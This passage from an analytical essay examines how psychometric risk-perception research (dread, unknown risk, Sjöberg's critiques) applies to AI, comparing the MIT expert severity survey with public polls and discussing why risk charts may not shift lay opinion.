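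Another of his objections concerns whose risk people are rating. People usually see risks as larger for others than for themselves, and the gap is widest where they think they can protect themselves, as with smoking. In a 1999 survey by Sjöberg's group, a representative sample of Swedes saw the risks of information technology as mainly a problem for other people. Something similar seems to hold for AI. In the October 2025 Clearer Thinking survey of 403 Americans, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. According to Sjöberg, people who aren't told whose risk to rate tend to rate the risk to others. The question "How risky is AI?" may therefore measure something different from "How risky is AI for you?"

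His sharpest criticism came in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), which argued that nearly all the studies had used the same method, so their agreement was no evidence that the method was valid. If researchers keep averaging answers to much the same list of questions, they will keep finding much the same factors, whether or not those factors drive people's judgments. The 2013 survey by Fox-Glassman and Weber is open to this objection because it asked almost the same questions as in 1978. It shows that the pattern is stable but not that other questions would produce it.

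Sjöberg also questioned the contrast between experts and the public. The experts in *Rating the Risks* were risk assessors who judged all 30 hazards, and he didn't believe anyone could be an expert on such different things. He found that specialists' judgments had much the same structure as the public's. They rated a risk much lower than the public did only when managing it was their own job. Nuclear specialists saw less risk in nuclear power than the public did, but about as much in radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses.

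The psychometric researchers had studied individuals before Sjöberg published these criticisms. Kraus and Slovic (1988), in *Taxonomic Analysis of Perceived Risk*, found that the importance of the various qualities differed between people and between hazards, but not enough to invalidate the earlier results based on averages. Later defences of this kind did not persuade Sjöberg. In *Are Received Risk Perception Models Alive and Well?* (2002), he complained that two newer papers had drawn optimistic conclusions despite finding the same low explained variance.

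### Is dread a cause of judged risk?

A correlation between dread and riskiness has at least three possible explanations. Dread may make people judge a hazard riskier, or people may come to dread what they already think is risky. "Risky" may also partly mean "dreadful", so that the two questions overlap. Sjöberg thought dread was probably a consequence of perceived risk, and complained that psychometric researchers had treated correlations as if they showed causes.

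The dread factor, at least as a whole, certainly has some overlap in meaning with riskiness. It includes fatal consequences and catastrophic potential, which almost anyone would count as part of a risk, including an analyst who multiplies probability by severity. So the dread factor predicts riskiness partly because people call deadly things risky.

The single scale for dread, which asks whether people can think about a hazard calmly, differs from the dread factor. *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993) reanalyzed Slovic's averages for 84 products, technologies and activities, using the same set of characteristics to predict dread and perceived risk separately. If people meant the same thing by both, the two predictions should have looked alike.

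Dread and perceived risk overlap, but people's own estimates of deaths affect what they call risky much more than what they dread. The number of deaths that people expected in an average year was the second strongest predictor of perceived risk, with a standardized weight of .37 (the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, for a change of one standard deviation in the predictor). Its weight for dread was .05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Effects on future generations had the largest weight for both (.77 for perceived risk and .57 for dread). Newness and voluntariness had almost no influence on either once the other characteristics were taken into account.

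Gregory and Mendelsohn also found that people gave lower risk ratings to things that brought them pleasure or benefited the economy. They concluded that a risk rating is partly a net rating, with some of the benefits already subtracted. Personal pleasure had a stronger effect on ratings of technologies than on ratings of products and activities. This may help explain why the Italian workers, many of whom presumably found ChatGPT useful, rated generative AI much less risky than its dread score would suggest.

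None of this shows whether a hazard's qualities affect how risky people judge it to be, or the other way round. An experiment can test this by changing the qualities and seeing how the ratings change. Kraus and Slovic did something close to this in 1988, according to the review by Willis and colleagues. They gave 96 people descriptions of 32 unnamed hazards, each made up of seven qualities from psychometric research. People knew only that the hazards came from a particular technology, such as pesticides, railways or nuclear reactors. The seven qualities explained 92–96% of the variation in the average risk ratings, depending on the technology. For individuals, the median was 69%, with a range from 27% to 98%.

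The participants had little information besides the qualities, so we would expect the qualities to explain a lot. The experiment does show that a description can change how risky something seems, which is the causal direction Slovic's theory requires. It can't show that the same qualities matter most when people judge something they have used, read about and argued over for years.

### A test with a thousand risks

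The largest test so far comes from *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, the source of the Basel Risk Norms, which cover 1,004 risks. In that study, 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe 100 items were, on a scale from −100 to 100. A separate group of 2,360 people each rated 20 items on the nine standard scales.

The Basel data avoid one weakness of the early studies because different people rated dread and riskiness. When the same person rates both, a general dislike of the hazard can raise both ratings. With separate groups, a correlation between the two has to come from something that many people share.

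The researchers compared the nine scales with models built from language embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Some embeddings came from huge collections of text, and another came from a project in which people gave the first words that a cue word brought to mind. The researchers fitted each model to some of the risks and tested it on the others.

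| Basis of the prediction | Share of variance in average risk ratings |
|---|---|
| Nine psychometric scales | 81.8% |
| Word associations | 74.9% |
| Best text embedding | 71.9% |
| Word associations and text together | 79.4% |
| Nine scales and word associations together | 91.0% |

This result partly answers Sjöberg's charge of repetition. The nine scales predicted ratings of risks that were not used to fit the model, and did so better than any single language model. But a combination of language models did about as well as the scales without any psychometric questions. Adding word associations to the scales explained another 9 points, so the scales did not capture everything. What they missed was partly emotional and partly related to how common and familiar a word is. All of these figures are for averages, so they do not address Sjöberg's point about individuals.

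The Basel data, which covered a thousand risks, fit the two-factor map less well. Two dimensions accounted for almost 80% of the variation in the nine scales, but most of that came from the first, which correlated .82 with riskiness. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and being unknown to the people exposed, which should define the unknown factor, were related to the first dimension at least as strongly as to the second. The researchers suggest that splitting risk perception into dread and unknown may oversimplify it.

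The article gives no separate result for AI, though the underlying data are public. The AI rating in those data reflects opinion from shortly before the launch of ChatGPT and the current wave of AI products, as the researchers finished collecting answers on 10 October 2022. The norms also include only single words and two-word phrases, so they cannot cover the separate uses of AI that the German surveys compared.

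### Do the factors hold inside one technology?

Most of the evidence for the two factors comes from lists of very different hazards, such as bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power. Lists this varied are bound to show some broad contrast between frightening and harmless things. A map of AI risks covers a single technology, so the factors might look different there.

The factors differ between diseases and vaccines. *Public health crisis as a stress test* found that lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor, separate from dread, in two of its four cases. If these two qualities also separate from dread in ratings of AI, a single dread score would mix people's fear of AI with their sense of having no say in it, and two AI risks could get the same score for opposite reasons.

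Slovic's own group examined single technologies in the 1980s. Kraus and Slovic mapped railway hazards alone and found a structure that resembled the usual one in some important ways but not others. The hazards were very diverse, and people judged some of them nearly as serious as nuclear reactors. A particular hazard can therefore belong in a quite different part of the map from the one its technology's average rating suggests.

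For cars, the factors were related to the original two but not the same. In *Perception of Risk from Automobile Safety Defects*, Slovic, MacGregor and Kraus (1987) asked people to rate descriptions of defects of the kind that lead to a recall. One factor was how uncontrollable the damage would be, which is close to dread. The other was how far the manufacturer could have foreseen the defect. This second factor concerns blame, which hardly arises for hazards such as swimming but does for AI, where people can ask whether a company should have known what its system would do.

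In *Perception of risk in automotive systems*, people rated 30 parts of a car, such as brakes and steering. The two factors were whether a driver could control the consequences of a failure and whether anyone could see the failure coming. Both were closely related to judged risk, the wish for regulation, and whether people expected to comply with a recall. But people who say they would take their car to a garage may not do it, and the psychometric studies generally record what people say about hazards rather than what they do about them.

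The closest thing to a single-technology study of AI is the Clearer Thinking survey, though it measured only concern. Travis M. reports in *What concerns people about AI?* that 403 Americans rated 16 possible problems from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". About half saw only a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer text, on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect.

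A single dominant factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers, and the average correlation between pairs of concerns was .48. That factor describes how people differ from one another, so it can't show whether the risks themselves vary along one dimension or two.

The order of the 16 concerns is more informative about the theory. AI misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Autonomous weapons came sixth and handing control over to AI seventh. Superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, came thirteenth, below plagiarism and students secretly using AI for assignments. Some neighbouring items were too close to separate, but the top three were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve.

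People ranked superintelligence low, even though the longer description mentioned the end of all life on earth and the possibility that nobody could control such a system. If dread drove concern, one would expect superintelligence near the top. People may have ranked it low because they thought it unlikely, or because scams and fake videos were already part of their lives. Participants didn't rate dread or likelihood, so the survey can't distinguish people who didn't find superintelligence frightening from people who found it frightening but unlikely.

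## What does an expected-harm map of AI risks show, and how should lay readers react?

Specialists who rate AI risks by severity rank them very differently from the Americans in the Clearer Thinking survey, who put superintelligence near the bottom. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity & Concern*, a web page of interactive charts, compares 24 AI risks based on a survey of 272 experts. AI systems with dangerous capabilities tie for the highest average severity. The charts arrange risks by likelihood and severity, so they are expected-harm maps in a loose sense, though none plots expected harm itself.

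### The survey behind the charts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. The participants came from 37 countries and included AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 participants completed all three.

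The 24 risks came from an earlier MIT catalogue, which sorted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Experts judged severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm. An expert who put 20 points on the top level estimated a 20% chance that the risk would cause catastrophic harm within five years.

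| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The scale had similar descriptions for eight other kinds of harm, such as damage to privacy, democracy and the environment. Experts spread their points once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and again for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual.

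| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. With pragmatic mitigations, their estimates fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competitive dynamics, but stayed at 5% or more for every risk.

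Lay readers could easily misunderstand these percentages. A loss of $100 billion or a global loss of privacy counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies, so 21.5% is not the chance that dangerous capabilities will kill a million people. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. Readers also can't simply combine the 18 risks. If the risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The researchers warn against this reading because they never asked about the joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

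They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than other experts do, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

### What the charts plot

The scatterplot places each risk by its expected severity, from left to right, and its likelihood of "significant harm", from bottom to top. Filled and outlined markers stand for the two scenarios, and the line between a risk's two markers shows how far mitigation would shift it.

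The experts gave only one set of 100 points per risk and scenario, so both axes must come from the same points, and the severity axis already includes probability. But people tend to read a chart like this as showing separately how bad an event would be and how likely it is. If an expert thinks an event would kill millions but almost certainly won't happen, nearly all of that expert's points go on level 1, and the risk ends up on the left of the chart among the mild ones. Multiplying the two positions to estimate expected harm would count probability twice.

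The heatmap has a row for each risk and a column for each of the five levels. Colours are stronger where experts assigned more points, and each row ends with an average. Another chart ranks risks by the share of experts who named them among their top three concerns.

The severity ranking is a bar chart that by default shows the share of points experts gave to the catastrophic level. Readers can switch to another level, the average or the full spread of points. The page describes the default bars as the percentage "who chose Catastrophic", which is misleading because experts spread points across levels. A bar of 21.5% means that experts gave catastrophe a 21.5% chance on average, not that about one in five expects it.

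### Two risks with the same average

The mean severity of a risk is

M = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

where p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities of the five levels. Imagine a steady risk, for which experts put all 100 points on level 3, and a gamble, for which they put 50 points on level 1 and 50 on level 5. The steady risk has a mean of 3.0. So does the gamble, since half of 1 plus half of 5 is 3. Yet the steady risk will hurt or kill fewer than a hundred people, and the gamble has an even chance of a catastrophe that could kill more than a million.

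The averages match because the numbers 1 to 5 are equally spaced labels for ordered levels, while each step on the financial scale multiplies the loss by roughly a hundred. If level 3 means a loss of about $10 million, the steady risk has an expected loss of $10 million. The gamble has an expected loss of at least $50 billion, 5,000 times as much.

The average can reverse the order of two risks. A risk with half its points on level 3 and half on level 4 has a mean of 3.5, so it ranks above the gamble. But if level 4 means a loss of about $1 billion, that risk's expected loss is about $505 million, roughly a hundredth of the gamble's.

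On the MIT scale, the road with ten deaths a year would almost certainly be at level 3, with 50 deaths over five years, for a mean of about 3.0. The dam with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of bursting has about a 0.5% chance of a level 4 disaster over the same period and otherwise does no harm (level 1), so its mean is 1.015. The two have equal expected harm, but people who dread catastrophes would probably rank the dam above the road, while its mean severity is almost at the bottom of the scale.

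The MIT charts do show differences that are lost in the average. In the heatmap, the steady risk would have one strongly coloured cell in the middle of its row, while the gamble would have a paler cell at each end. The severity ranking would show a 0% chance of catastrophe for the steady risk and 50% for the gamble. The real results show a smaller difference of this kind. Dangerous capabilities and false information are only 0.05 apart in mean severity, but the chance of catastrophe is 21.5% for the first and 12.8% for the second. The scatterplot is harder to judge, because whether the steady risk or the gamble sits higher depends on which levels count as significant harm. If level 3 counts, the steady risk has a 100% chance of significant harm and sits above the gamble, which has 50%. If only level 5 counts, the gamble sits higher.

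The top severity level runs from a million deaths to human extinction, so two risks with the same catastrophic share could differ by a factor of thousands in how many people they might kill.

The severity charts leave out lack of control and unfairness, but the same survey has evidence on both. Experts also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. They judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and companies that supply computing power and data among the least. They put most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. In psychometric terms, the people most vulnerable to AI's risks have little control over them.

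Even the experts departed from the severity ranking when they could freely choose their top concerns. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked twentieth by severity but eighth among those concerns. This may be partly because only people with relevant expertise rated severity, while everybody could name any risk as a concern.

### How experts and the public differ

When lay people and experts disagreed about nuclear power, the public was alarmed and the experts were calm. Surveys of general attitudes to AI show a similar split. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, along with a separate group of AI experts. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 51% of the adults but only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited. The public was still wary in a more recent Pew survey, cited in *No matter how you ask,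 more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), with 52% more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned.

Lay people can feel worse about AI than experts do without thinking a disaster is more likely. The most recent large survey of both groups, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, ran in May and June 2026. It asked for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) said 70%, and the general public said 35%.

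One possible explanation is that the public expects AI to progress more slowly. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic. In the forecasting survey, the median expert gave a 5% chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 if progress was rapid, and 1% if it was slow. Somebody who expects slow progress could therefore dislike AI intensely and still give a catastrophe a low probability. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

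The estimates also depend on which experts researchers ask. The forecasting survey's median expert thought that if a major harm event came by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying this by 62% gives a rough figure of 16% by 2031. The MIT panel gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe over a similar period, although its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. The MIT definition also covers harms such as the collapse of democracy, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the MIT panel seems more pessimistic.

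Ordinary AI researchers have different priorities from either panel. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 of them in 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. Asked to pick from a list of possible harms, they chose the same top three as the British public had in 2023: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Researchers' views may have changed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

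The best comparison of expert and public views on individual risks is still *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, in which 119 academic AI researchers, most of them in Germany, rated the same 71 scenarios as the German public. The researchers' average risk score was 19.3, compared with 34.7 for the public. The gap varied greatly between scenarios.

| In ten years, AI … | Experts' risk score | Public's risk score | Difference |
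|---|---|---|---|
| flies airplanes by itself | −13.0 | 37.0 | +50.0 |
| independently drives automobiles | −11.1 | 36.1 | +47.2 |
| decides on medical treatments | 12.8 | 45.9 | +33.1 |
| administers justice | 39.5 | 64.6 | +25.1 |
| escapes human control | 43.9 | 57.2 | +13.3 |
| destroys humanity | 30.7 | 42.3 | +11.6 |
| destroys many jobs | 46.4 | 48.7 | +2.3 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | 61.5 | 45.8 | −15.7 |
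| independently writes news | 70.2 | 50.3 | −19.9 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 62.3 | 38.2 | −24.1 |

Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so a difference of less than roughly 25 points could be due to chance. The large gaps at the top of the table are more reliable. As the dread factor would suggest, the top scenarios involve machines that take over decisions about people's lives, where a mistake could kill. Bias, machine-written news and surveillance rank at the bottom because they do harm gradually and seldom kill anyone directly.

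The scenarios about catastrophe fit the dread theory less well. The public saw more risk than the experts did in AI that destroys humanity or escapes control, but the gap was smaller than the average difference of 15.4. The public rated these scenarios no higher relative to the others than the experts did.

Experts also seem to give risk less weight than the public does when they judge AI's overall value, but this depends on whether the analysis compares people or scenarios. Across people, perceived risk had a weight of −0.20 among experts and −0.36 among the public, so experts who saw more risk in AI than their peers were only slightly more negative about it. Across scenarios, the weights were almost the same (−0.48 and −0.50), so both groups marked down risky scenarios by about the same amount.

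### Predictions about lay readers

The two factors suggest how lay readers would reorder the 24 MIT risks. Without lay ratings of those risks for dread and unknown risk, every prediction in the table is inferred from other hazards. Testing the predictions would take two groups of lay people who read the definitions and rate each risk for riskiness, dread and unknown risk, with only one group seeing the charts.

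| Risk or rating | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that pursues its own goals | Lay readers rank it higher than the experts did | They rate it high for dread but not especially risky |
| Weapons and cyberattacks; dangerous capabilities | They stay near the top | They drop to the middle despite high dread ratings |
| Competitive dynamics; governance failure | They fall | Readers rate them low for dread but among the riskiest |
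| Overreliance and unsafe use | It stays low | It rises although readers don't dread it |
| Lack of transparency | Its riskiness depends on dread alone, but an accident would seem a strong warning | Readers rate it much riskier than its dread score implies, or see little warning in an accident |
| Dread, control and fairness ratings | The charts leave them alone | Readers who saw the charts give different ratings |
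| Estimates of likelihood | The charts raise them | Readers who saw the charts give the same or lower estimates |

Competitive dynamics should fall furthest in lay readers' ranking. It ties for first in the experts' ranking, but it is a condition that makes other harms more likely, and a race between companies is hard to dread in itself. Power centralization, fourth on the experts' list, is harder to predict, because its unfairness should raise dread but the lack of any sudden or deadly event should lower it.

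The prediction about AI that pursues its own goals is the one most likely to fail. Such an AI would be uncontrollable and potentially deadly, and few people would have chosen to be exposed to it. The experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual but left it out of their top five for mean severity, so lay readers could rank it higher. The poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) supports the prediction, though people can see a risk without ranking it above others. The low rank of superintelligence in the Clearer Thinking survey and the German ratings of AI that destroys humanity count against the prediction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people, in which existential risk did worst across all demographic groups and risks to jobs and children did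 best. That test measured how well messages could mobilise people, which may differ from how risky people think something is.

If the prediction fails, the dread ratings will help explain why. A low dread score from lay people would mean only that runaway AI belongs elsewhere on the factor map. If they gave it a high dread score but still didn't think it very risky, dread would be a poor guide to risk judgments about AI, though they might also be discounting runaway AI as unlikely. Researchers could check for discounting by asking half the participants how risky each thing would be if it happened. If people are discounting, that half should rate runaway AI as riskier than the other half does.

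Fraud and scams also test dread theory, which predicts that people will rank them below runaway AI because they seldom kill and rarely threaten a whole society. Existing surveys suggest the opposite. Americans put AI scams second among their concerns, and the Italian workers rated identity theft far riskier than generative AI. Familiarity and personal exposure would be more likely explanations than dread if scams again ranked above runaway AI in a study that measured dread.

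The last two rows of the table concern the effect of the charts. The charts' numbers carry no information about control, fairness or how calmly people can think about a risk, so they give readers no reason to change those ratings. But the MIT panel's figures for AI are probably higher than most lay readers expect, unlike the official figures in the nuclear debate, so a reader who believes the panel should think disaster more likely than before.

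Readers' reactions may also depend on which number they see. Mean severities of 3.49 and 3.44 give them little reason to reorder two risks, but chances of catastrophe of 21.5% and 12.8% might, because lay people already care about catastrophe. Researchers could test this by showing one group the mean severities and another the chances of catastrophe. If both groups reordered the risks to the same extent, catastrophic potential would matter less to readers of these charts than the psychometric studies imply.

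## Why might a map of expected harm leave opinion unchanged?

A reader could believe every figure in the MIT charts and still rank the risks of AI as before. Psychologists have several explanations for this. They tested almost all of them on other subjects, including the death penalty, electric shocks, refugee camps and nanotechnology, so most apply to AI only by analogy.

An opinion about a risk includes at least an attitude and a belief, and a chart may change one without changing the other. Researchers who study views on capital punishment ask people whether they favour it (an attitude) and whether they think it reduces crime (a belief). The matching questions about AI would be how risky people find it and how likely they think a disaster is. The MIT charts bear directly only on the second question.

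### Accepting the number, keeping the rating

In his 1987 article, Slovic discussed the claim that living near a nuclear plant for a year is as risky as driving an extra three miles. At American road death rates of the time, driving three miles carried about a one in 14 million chance of death. A resident could accept that figure completely and still see the two risks differently. The resident chooses to drive and controls the car, and a crash would kill a few people at most. The plant stays whether or not the neighbours want it, they can do nothing to make it safer, and an accident could empty the district. Slovic wrote that many people think such comparisons give too little consideration to the differences between the two kinds of risk.

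On this account nobody has misunderstood anything. The comparison answers a question about expected deaths, and the resident had a different question. (How audiences react to comparisons of this kind in practice is a matter for experiments.)

In the large German survey of AI scenarios, ratings of likelihood and risk were unrelated, which also suggests that a map of expected harm might leave opinion unchanged. But the survey can't show that readers of a chart would accept its probabilities and then rate the risks by other qualities.

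### Strong prior views

Slovic also warned that strong initial views resist change because they affect how people interpret new information. Evidence that fits those views seems reliable, and evidence that doesn't seems mistaken or unrepresentative.

The classic experiment is by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half for and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one showing that executions deter murder and one showing that they don't, with criticisms of both. On scales from −8 to 8, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points better conducted than the other, and opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

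The same mixed evidence seemed to have driven the two camps apart. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people and got nearly the same results, but they argued that the design can't show polarization. The original 48 students all read the same mixture, so there was no comparison group, and they judged for themselves how much their minds had changed. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence they had read. They found no backlash in any of the three experiments in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, one of which used a nationally representative sample.

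Other studies also find that people rarely become more extreme. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) found that mixed evidence polarizes people only infrequently. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood) reports five experiments, covering more than 10,100 people and 52 political issues, in which no factual correction strengthened the false belief it was meant to correct.

The part of the 1979 study that has held up is its finding that people judge unwelcome evidence more harshly. Someone who thinks talk of AI catastrophe is hype will probably call the MIT panel unrepresentative, which is a fair criticism because its members volunteered. If people respond to evidence about AI as they do to evidence about the death penalty, that reader will still raise their own estimate a little. Prior views are therefore a reason to expect a chart to have a small effect on opinion, but a poor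 reason to expect no effect.

### People who have not made up their minds

According to Slovic, people without strong views have the opposite problem, because how a risk is presented can decide what they think of it. His example was giving death rates instead of survival rates. Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival, but some patients would die during or soon after the operation. When the researchers gave the outcomes as survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they gave the same outcomes as death rates.

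The period a figure covers can matter too. *Determining Risks with Statistics* recounts how Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein looked for a way to persuade drivers to wear seat belts. The chance of dying on any one car trip is about one in 4 million, which sounds negligible, but over the roughly 50,000 trips people make in a lifetime, the chance of dying is about one in 80.

The makers of an AI chart also choose how to express a risk. The MIT panel put the chance that dangerous capabilities will cause a catastrophe at 21.5% over five years. Spread evenly, that is about 4.7% a year, or one in 21. A reader with no settled view might well react differently to these two versions of the same judgment, though this is a guess based on the evidence about seat belts and cancer treatments.

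Many Americans seem undecided about AI. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 40% of adults expected its effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative, 16% expected it to be positive, 31% expected equal good and harm, and 13% weren't sure. When asked how AI would affect them personally, 19% weren't sure. Expecting equal good and harm can be a firm view, though, and national opinion has hardly changed for three years. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer and has stayed between 50% and 52% in each survey since (Pew Research Center, 2026).

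A 2026 survey at Harvard offers some support for the idea that people new to the subject change their opinions most. After a talk and a two-sided conversation about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, the audience's median estimate of the risk, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the shift was smaller among people who already knew the subject well (a correlation of −.38). However, these people had chosen to attend and heard a speaker make a case, which is very different from glancing at a bar chart.

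Kuhn and Lao observed that neutral people who read mixed evidence often form a moderate opinion, which they preferred to call "articulating a position" rather than polarizing. Readers who have never thought about which AI risks matter most may form an opinion in a similar way when they see a chart of those risks, and they are the least likely to come away unchanged.

### Feelings that ignore probability

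People may also judge a hazard by how they feel about it instead of calculating its expected harm. In what Slovic and colleagues call the *affect heuristic*, a quick sense that something is good or bad guides judgments of both its risks and its benefits. People usually give lower benefit ratings to the technologies they rate as riskier. Among technologies in use, one would expect the opposite, since few people would put up with something dangerous and useless.

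Melissa Finucane, Ali Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson tested the idea in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). Participants' ratings of risk and benefit were more strongly opposed when they had little time to answer, as expected if they were relying on a general impression. The researchers then gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits. Those who read that nuclear power had large benefits tended to lower their rating of its risks, even though the text hadn't mentioned risks.

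People rated the riskier German AI scenarios as less useful. This fits the heuristic, but it could also be because riskier uses of AI really are less useful. If feelings do drive these ratings, explaining what AI is good for might change perceived risk more than a chart of harms would.

In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), George Loewenstein, Elke Weber, Christopher Hsee and Ned Welch argued that people's emotional reactions to a danger often differ from their considered assessment of it, and that when the two conflict, the emotion often determines what they do. Feelings depend heavily on how vividly a person can picture the outcome and very little on its probability. In a 1972 experiment by Alan Monat, James Averill and Richard Lazarus, people awaiting a possible electric shock showed much the same physical anxiety whether the chance of it was 5%, 50% or 100%.

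The table shows how much the typical participant in Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) would pay to avoid a frightening outcome, compared with a merely unwelcome one.

| Outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability rose from 1% to 99%, the payment grew 18-fold for money but only 1.4-fold for the shock. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this pattern *probability neglect*.

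If readers treat AI catastrophes as they treat shocks, they will get little from the MIT scatterplot's comparison of its two scenarios. Someone who feels the same about a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and a 12% chance will see almost no benefit in the precautions that separate the two scenarios.

But probability neglect requires strong emotion, and it's unclear how many people feel that strongly about AI catastrophe. Roser cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Concern reported to a pollster is much milder than the fear of someone waiting for a shock, and people in the Clearer Thinking survey ranked superintelligence below plagiarism. Readers who feel little about a scenario may weigh its probability quite sensibly or not think about it at all.

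### Large numbers of victims

Severity, the other axis of the map, raises a similar difficulty. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues described *psychophysical numbing*, in which each further death adds less to people's reaction than the one before. They asked people how many lives, at minimum, a hypothetical medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Participants also saw more value in saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000.

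Some analysts had used the formula N^α, with α above 1, for the social cost of large accidents, but numbing implies an α below 1. With α = 0.5, the invented dam from the first section scores 0.001 × √10,000, or 0.1 a year, and the invented road still scores 10. The dam therefore looks a hundred times less serious than the road, whereas with α = 1.25 it looked ten times more serious.

This seems to clash with the dread factor, in which catastrophic potential makes a hazard seem riskier. Both could be true if people react strongly to the possibility of a catastrophe but weakly to its size. For example, they may dread a dam that could drown a town, but their dread may not be ten times greater for a dam above a city.

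Numbing suggests that lay readers might hardly notice that the MIT scale puts a million deaths and human extinction on the same level. But the experiments were about the value of saving lives, and a person who cares little about the difference between one million and ten million deaths may still care a great deal about whether anyone survives.

### Values and trust

People can also resist a map because of what accepting it would imply about society. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people notice the dangers that discredit behaviour they already dislike. They classified ways of life on two dimensions, which Kahan explains in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. "Group" is how far people depend on one another rather than fend for themselves, and "grid" is how far rank, sex or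 family decides who may do what. On this theory, individualists doubt environmental risks because accepting them would justify restrictions on business, while egalitarians readily believe in them because they see industry as a source of injustice.

In early tests of the theory, Wildavsky's student Karl Dake used a separate questionnaire for each worldview, so one person could score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, and the theory made no clear prediction about that person. Kahan and his collaborators instead gave everyone one position on each of two scales. Their version, *cultural cognition*, adds psychological mechanisms to explain how values affect beliefs about risk.

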